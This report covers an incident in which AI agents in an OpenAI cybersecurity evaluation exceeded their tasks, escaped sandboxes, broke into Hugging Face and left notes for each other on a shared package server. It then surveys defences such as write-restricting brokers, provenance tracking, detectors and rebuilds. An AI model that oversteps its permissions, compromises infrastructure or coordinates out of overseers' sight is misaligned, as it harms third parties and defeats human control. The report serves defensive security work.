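One of OpenAI's explanations is that some tasks were impossible, or at least beyond any model it had tried. The cybersecurity test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes. METR also found that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. The agents also rarely gave up, and those that spent longer reasoning were more likely to join in.

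Another explanation is that training had rewarded agents for probing their surroundings. OpenAI found that this behaviour increased during a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the incident. The permissions-file case shows how training could encourage it. The task checked only whether the post had the right time, so the reward reinforced setting it through the permissions file.

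Anthropic found a milder example while training Claude Mythos Preview. A task required the model to delete files, but a bug had left it without a deletion tool, so it emptied the files instead. This was a valid solution, but Anthropic worried that rewarding it might teach the model to ignore implied restrictions.

The agents also had fewer safeguards than customers' agents do. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full abilities, so it ran them without its usual system prompts, safety classifiers and automatic review of risky actions. Its monitoring of the models' reasoning did not cover these evaluations either.

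These explanations fit the evidence well, but the behaviour isn't limited to OpenAI's cybersecurity test. OpenAI's attribution of the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events" is reasonable for the attack on Hugging Face, where the agents were told to hack something, though not that company. But the agents in May were trying to fill in a spreadsheet and find a scientific file, and the permissions file got in the way of a social media post. Tasks that an agent can't finish are common in ordinary work, because links break and people forget to grant access. Agents could complete every task in the study by Qu and colleagues within the rules, and they still went beyond those rules.

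### What production settings change

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure outside its task during the cybersecurity evaluation. In preliminary experiments, using Codex's production software and system prompt could cut that rate to less than 1% of its original level. OpenAI reports that using ChatGPT's production software and prompt can also cut it to less than 1%. Codex's automatic reviewer, which checks actions that need extra permissions, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested.

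The large drop is good news for people using those products because it suggests that much of the behaviour depended on OpenAI's evaluation setup. It is less reassuring for developers who run the same models in their own software, because they have to supply equivalent instructions and checks themselves. The finding also concerns deliberate attempts to compromise infrastructure, so it provides little evidence about accidental writes. An instruction to stay within the task doesn't help if the agent has no information that other programs load the file it is about to change.

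OpenAI reports the drop as a proportion and doesn't give the number of attempts that would remain, which matters when many agents share a server. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for the July experiments, and that a single agent started the main collection of notes. More than 50 others were using it within a few hours. Even if very few agents would start something like this on their own, others may join in once they find it.

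## Preventing, finding and removing dangerous artifacts

A sandboxed agent can still leave a dangerous file for another program, so developers need other defences as well as the sandbox. They can limit what an agent writes, how far other programs trust it, what those programs can access, and how long anything the agent leaves behind lasts. Each limit stops an attack at a different stage and misses some kinds of artifact.

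### Restricting writes

Commey (2026), in *Names Are Not Objects*, tested ZTAC, a strict design for coding agents on macOS. The agent starts with almost no rights and can't open the project's files, start programs or use the network itself. It sends each request to a broker, a separate program that decides whether to carry it out. The broker works out which file a request would actually change before it applies its rules, so an agent can't reach a protected file through a link with a harmless name.

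Inside the workspace, the broker allows any write that no rule restricts. By default, it refuses direct changes to Git's own records and asks a person to approve changes to files that other tools will later run. The rules cover the files that make a folder work as a virtual environment or Git repository, whatever the folder's name. Cursor's sandbox had missed both kinds of folder.

Commey ran 74 scripted attacks, eight of which planted a file for a tool outside the sandbox.

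| Defence | Attacks that succeeded (of 74) | Planted-file attacks that succeeded (of 8) | Ordinary workflows completed (of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowlist of tools | 66 | 8 | 7 |
| Allowlist and command sandbox | 56 | 8 | 7 |
| ZTAC | 2 | 0 | 4 |

ZTAC blocked three of the planted files and held the other five for approval. Those five counted as failed attacks because nobody approved them, but a tired reviewer might approve such files. Commey wrote the attacks and the defence, and the command sandbox was only an imitation of those in commercial products.

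The system makes the agent much harder to use. The three workflows that failed involved a virtual environment, a build that starts other programs, and a common Git shortcut. The agent also needed approval eight times in 46 ordinary operations. Many developers would probably switch such a system off, but an agent with a narrow job, like the research group's, might never need the missing features.

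Rules also have to cover files that don't exist yet. NVD records that Claude Code's sandbox once failed to protect its main settings file when that file was missing. Commey found a related flaw in ZTAC, whose rules were case-sensitive although the Mac's file system was not, so a new settings file with unusual capitals matched no rule. The broker now ignores capitalisation.

Restricting writes does little about files the agent is supposed to produce. Commey accepts that no rule can judge a test or build file that a developer will run later, and that somebody has to review the change. The list of protected files also needs updating whenever another tool starts running a new kind of file.

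### Restricting what other programs trust

The results file stops being dangerous once the nightly job accepts only a plain table. Settings files are harder to make safe because their purpose is to name commands. Cohen and colleagues recommend that tools require approval whenever an agent creates or changes a setting that runs something outside the sandbox. They also want tools to distinguish files written by the user, files that came with the project and files written by an agent. An editor could then run the team's own tasks as usual and require approval only for those written by an agent.

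An approval has to cover exactly what the reviewer saw. In an early version of ZTAC, after a reviewer approved a commit that fixed a typo, the agent could add a harmful file to the commit before using the approval. Commey fixed this by tying each approval to one request and the current state of the files it affects. Each approval now works only once and expires after ten minutes.

Helper programs should also run under the agent's limits where possible. ZTAC does this for programs the agent starts, using a sandbox built from the broker's own rules. When Commey removed those rules and kept only the limit to the workspace, seven more attacks succeeded. The sandbox breaks some helpers, and ZTAC doesn't cover programs the agent didn't start, such as an editor's Git extension.

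The research group could protect its nightly job by splitting it into two programs. One would read the results and draw the charts, but have no permission to change the website. The other would copy the finished images to the website without opening the results. This is privilege separation, one of the established operating-system techniques that Pirch and colleagues recommend for agents.

Notes and skills can't be restricted to data the way a plain table can, because a model reads facts and instructions as the same kind of text. Maloyan and Namiot propose that the agent's software label every memory entry, skill and settings file with its sources, and enforce limits based on those labels. A summary would inherit the labels of everything it drew on, so an outsider's text would still be traceable after the agent compacted a session. But the label from a single web page could then restrict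 what the agent may do with a long, otherwise trustworthy summary.

According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, skills don't have to come with a binding list of the files and other resources they need, so users can't tell whether a sandbox is tight enough. ChatGPT's plugins, which OpenAI shut down in 2024, could perform only the operations they had declared, but they were harder to write than skills, which contributed to their low adoption.

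### Reducing what a dangerous file can reach

Code in a file normally runs with the rights of the program that opens it. Giving agents separate accounts, caches and credentials therefore limits the damage even if every earlier defence fails.

The agent's own process needs this separation. In Commey's test, all ten attacks that bypassed the broker succeeded when that process ran without a sandbox. The agent could read another agent's files, approve its own request and shorten the log of its actions. Logs and approvals are reliable only if the agent's account can't change them.

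Separate credentials do not always isolate agents from each other. After OpenAI removed the shared credentials for its package server, agents still left each other notes there. Giving each run its own cache would probably have kept each run's notes separate, but every run would then have had to download its packages again.

This defence works least well on a developer's own computer. An agent with a separate account can't change the developer's home folder, but the developer still opens the project with full rights, and any editor task in it runs with those rights.

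### Throwing environments away

A disposable environment is a temporary machine or container that is deleted after the session, along with any stray settings, accounts and scheduled jobs inside it. The drawback used to be the wait for a new one to start. *DeltaBox* (2026) describes a sandbox that can save its state and return to it within milliseconds because it records only what has changed.

This protection doesn't cover anything that leaves the environment, and something usually has to leave. In the Cline incident, the job ran on a temporary machine, but its cache outlasted the machine. *Aegis OS* (2026) describes a system that has the agent edit a copy of the project, then inspects all the changes before applying any of them. It can also run a test, such as whether the program still compiles, and leave the real project untouched if the test fails. But a harmful editor task would pass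 that test because it doesn't affect compilation.

After an incident, rebuilding a machine is safer than cleaning it. Cleaning removes only what investigators find, whereas rebuilding from a copy made before the incident also removes what they miss. Rebuilding takes time and loses any work that can't safely be carried over. It doesn't cancel stolen keys, so the machine's operators also have to replace any credentials it held.

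### Which defences cover which artifacts

The ratings below are judgements from the cases and tests described so far, not measured success rates.

| Artifact | Restrict writes | Restrict trust | Restrict reach | Restrict duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved objects | Weak, because the agent has to save results | Strong with a format that holds only data | Limits the damage | Weak if the file leaves the environment |
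| Shared cache entries | Strong if the agent only needs to read the cache | Partial, because many checks miss altered contents | Strong with separate caches | Strong if the cache is deleted too |
| Settings that run commands | Strong for the files on the list | Strong if the tool asks before running them | Weak where the user's own editor runs them | Weak if the project folder stays |
| Notes, memory and skills | Weak for memory, stronger for skills | Weak, because models confuse facts and instructions | Limits what a misled agent can do | Strong, but useful notes disappear too |
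| Source code, tests and build files | None, because writing them is the job | Partial, through human review | Strong if tests and builds run in a sandbox | Weak, because the user keeps the work |
| Accounts, keys and scheduled jobs | Strong if the agent can't create them | Little effect | Strong with few rights and short-lived keys | Strong if a rebuild also replaces the keys |

Source code has the least protection because a programming agent must be able to change it. The best safeguard is to run the code in a sandbox until someone has reviewed it.

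### Comparing files before and after

Prevention will miss some artifacts, so somebody also has to look for them. People often don't notice harm on their own. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 68% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks where the agent's reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened.

The usual check is to list changes with Git, but this misses files outside the project and any that Git is set to ignore. Git also stores its history in an ordinary folder that an agent may be able to overwrite.

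The same researchers built YoloFS, a Linux file system that keeps an agent's changes separate until the user accepts them. The agent sees its edited files, while the originals stay unchanged. After each command, YoloFS also shows the agent what changed and lets it undo the changes. Besides exposing a change, this delays the trigger, because programs outside the session can't open the new version of a file until the user accepts it. However, an unattended job would also have to wait for that acceptance.

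In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, YoloFS protected the original files every time. Claude Code noticed the damage and reversed it in eight of them. In the other three, it accepted the changes as part of the job, leaving the user to catch them, and the test didn't measure whether users would. Two of those three involved overwritten settings, which suggests that an agent may be a poor judge of the files that matter most here.

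Across 112 simple, routine file tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. It also interrupted the user less than half as often with YoloFS.

### Following a file to the program that reads it

A comparison shows that a file changed, but not who changed it or what opened it afterwards. Provenance tracking records this as it happens.

*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tracker that runs in the Linux kernel. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that a monitor in the kernel is harder for a compromised agent to tamper with than one running beside the agent. Agent-Warden marks the agent's process and every process it starts. Any file that a marked process writes also gets the mark, as does any program that reads the file. Renaming the file doesn't remove the mark.

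In the test, an agent's script wrote and renamed a file, and an unrelated program later read it. An ordinary log of the agent's activity did not show the chain beyond that point. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 30 runs of each version on each of two computers, and slowed the work by 0.2% to 3.5%.

That is a good result, but one prepared scenario can't establish an error rate, and the test didn't count how often the tracker would connect unrelated events. Under the tracker's rules, a text editor that reads one marked file would mark everything it saves afterwards. The marks also disappear when the computer restarts, so they might be gone before a nightly job runs.

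A monitoring tool could use such records to alert when a trusted program runs something an agent wrote. Cohen and colleagues say that Pillar's commercial product records this sequence and that all seven of their sandbox escapes produce it. They give no figures for missed attacks or false alarms, and the only evidence comes from Pillar, which sells the product. False alarms could be common because developers routinely run code written by agents.

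### How accurate the alarms are

The best measurements come from King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*. They recorded 4,047 agent sessions, some with attacks, and tested whether detectors could tell the malicious sessions from the harmless ones. Each detector's score is the chance that it rates a random malicious session as more suspicious than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

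Falco, a widely used open-source monitor, scored only 0.57 with its default rules. A language model trained on records of system activity scored 0.92 on attack families absent from its training data. When the detectors also had the agent's messages, they averaged 0.98 on attacks that set up persistence in several stages, but that figure is based on 24 malicious sessions, and the training data included attacks of the same kind.

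Even 0.92 could mean many false alarms. Suppose a detector catches 90% of malicious sessions and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If one session in a thousand is malicious, the detector will raise about 55 false alarms for each attack it finds.

The test is also poorly suited to delayed effects, because each detector saw one finished session and nothing after it. The main scores counted a session as malicious only if the attack had taken effect. When King and colleagues also counted sessions where harmful material was present but had not yet taken effect, the scores of the detectors they rechecked fell by 0.08 to 0.18. A dangerous file that has not yet been triggered is a similar case.

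Detectors developed on one agent may also work less well on another. One detector's score fell to 0.66 on a different agent because it relied on the number of temporary files, which the original agent's software created in every session.

### A review after one session

Suppose the research group asks its agent to add humidity to the daily charts. Before the session, a separate account records a fingerprint of every file the agent might affect. The agent can't change this record. After the session, the group checks the files against this record before the nightly job runs or anyone opens the project in an editor. It uses a comparison tool that ignores the project's settings, because Git can run helper programs named in them.

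| Location | Legitimate change | Reason to look closer |
|---|---|---|
| Results folder | A new table with a humidity column | An unexpected format, or changes to old results |
| Source code and tests | Edits that deal with humidity | Changes to unrelated build steps |
| Project settings and virtual environment | Usually none | Any new command that runs automatically |
| Caches | New entries from the session | Changes to entries that other jobs use |
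| Instruction files and notes | A note on the humidity sensor's units | A password, or a broad rule that nobody requested |
| Home folder, scheduled jobs and accounts | None | Any change |

In the comparison, the group finds the expected code, a new test, a results table, some cache files and a note about units. They also find an editor task that formats the code whenever someone opens the project. The agent's log shows that it added the task after a formatting check failed. The task is harmless, but nobody asked for it, so the group removes it and formats the code by hand. They also delete the new cache files, which the programs can recreate.

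The group doesn't need to rebuild anything, because it can explain every change and nothing outside the workspace has changed. It should rebuild if it finds an unexplained account or startup command, if an unapproved command has already run outside the sandbox, or if somebody could have altered the fingerprints. Deleting the suspicious file then wouldn't undo anything else the command had done. The group would restore the machine to its state before the session, carry over only reviewed code and plain tables, and replace every credential the command could have read.

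### OpenAI's repairs

A rebuild can fail, as OpenAI found in July 2026. The rebuilt package server went online on 6 July with the known weak points blocked, and three early attempts to reach outside sites through it failed. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July. The rebuild had removed the agents' plugins and accounts, but the new server still had flaws that OpenAI didn't know about.

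OpenAI began a more extensive repair on 20 July, reinstalling the machines it knew were compromised and rebuilding the whole cluster, along with its database and storage. By 23 July it had shut down the family of models mainly responsible, except for one version that it found and stopped on 29 July.

In its published hardening plan, OpenAI assumes that any single machine or service may be compromised. The virtual machines for high-risk code have network limits around each sandbox and around the cluster. Technical controls prevent that code from reaching the internet directly or through another service. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that sandboxes can still reach. This is the most relevant change for artifacts because agents left them on the package server.

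For detection, the plan adds sensors on individual machines, decoys that raise an alarm when touched, and regular attacks by OpenAI's own models. Other models monitor the agents' reasoning and actions. The goal is to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning. If an alert pages the responsible teams and staff can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, they should pause the activity.

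OpenAI says that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents often described their plans openly. However, OpenAI made the assessment after it knew what to look for, and it gives no false-alarm rate. Parts of the plan were still in development when OpenAI published it. The plan also doesn't mention keeping a record of which files agents wrote. Such a record would have helped responders find the key material in the package server's cache before other agents used it.
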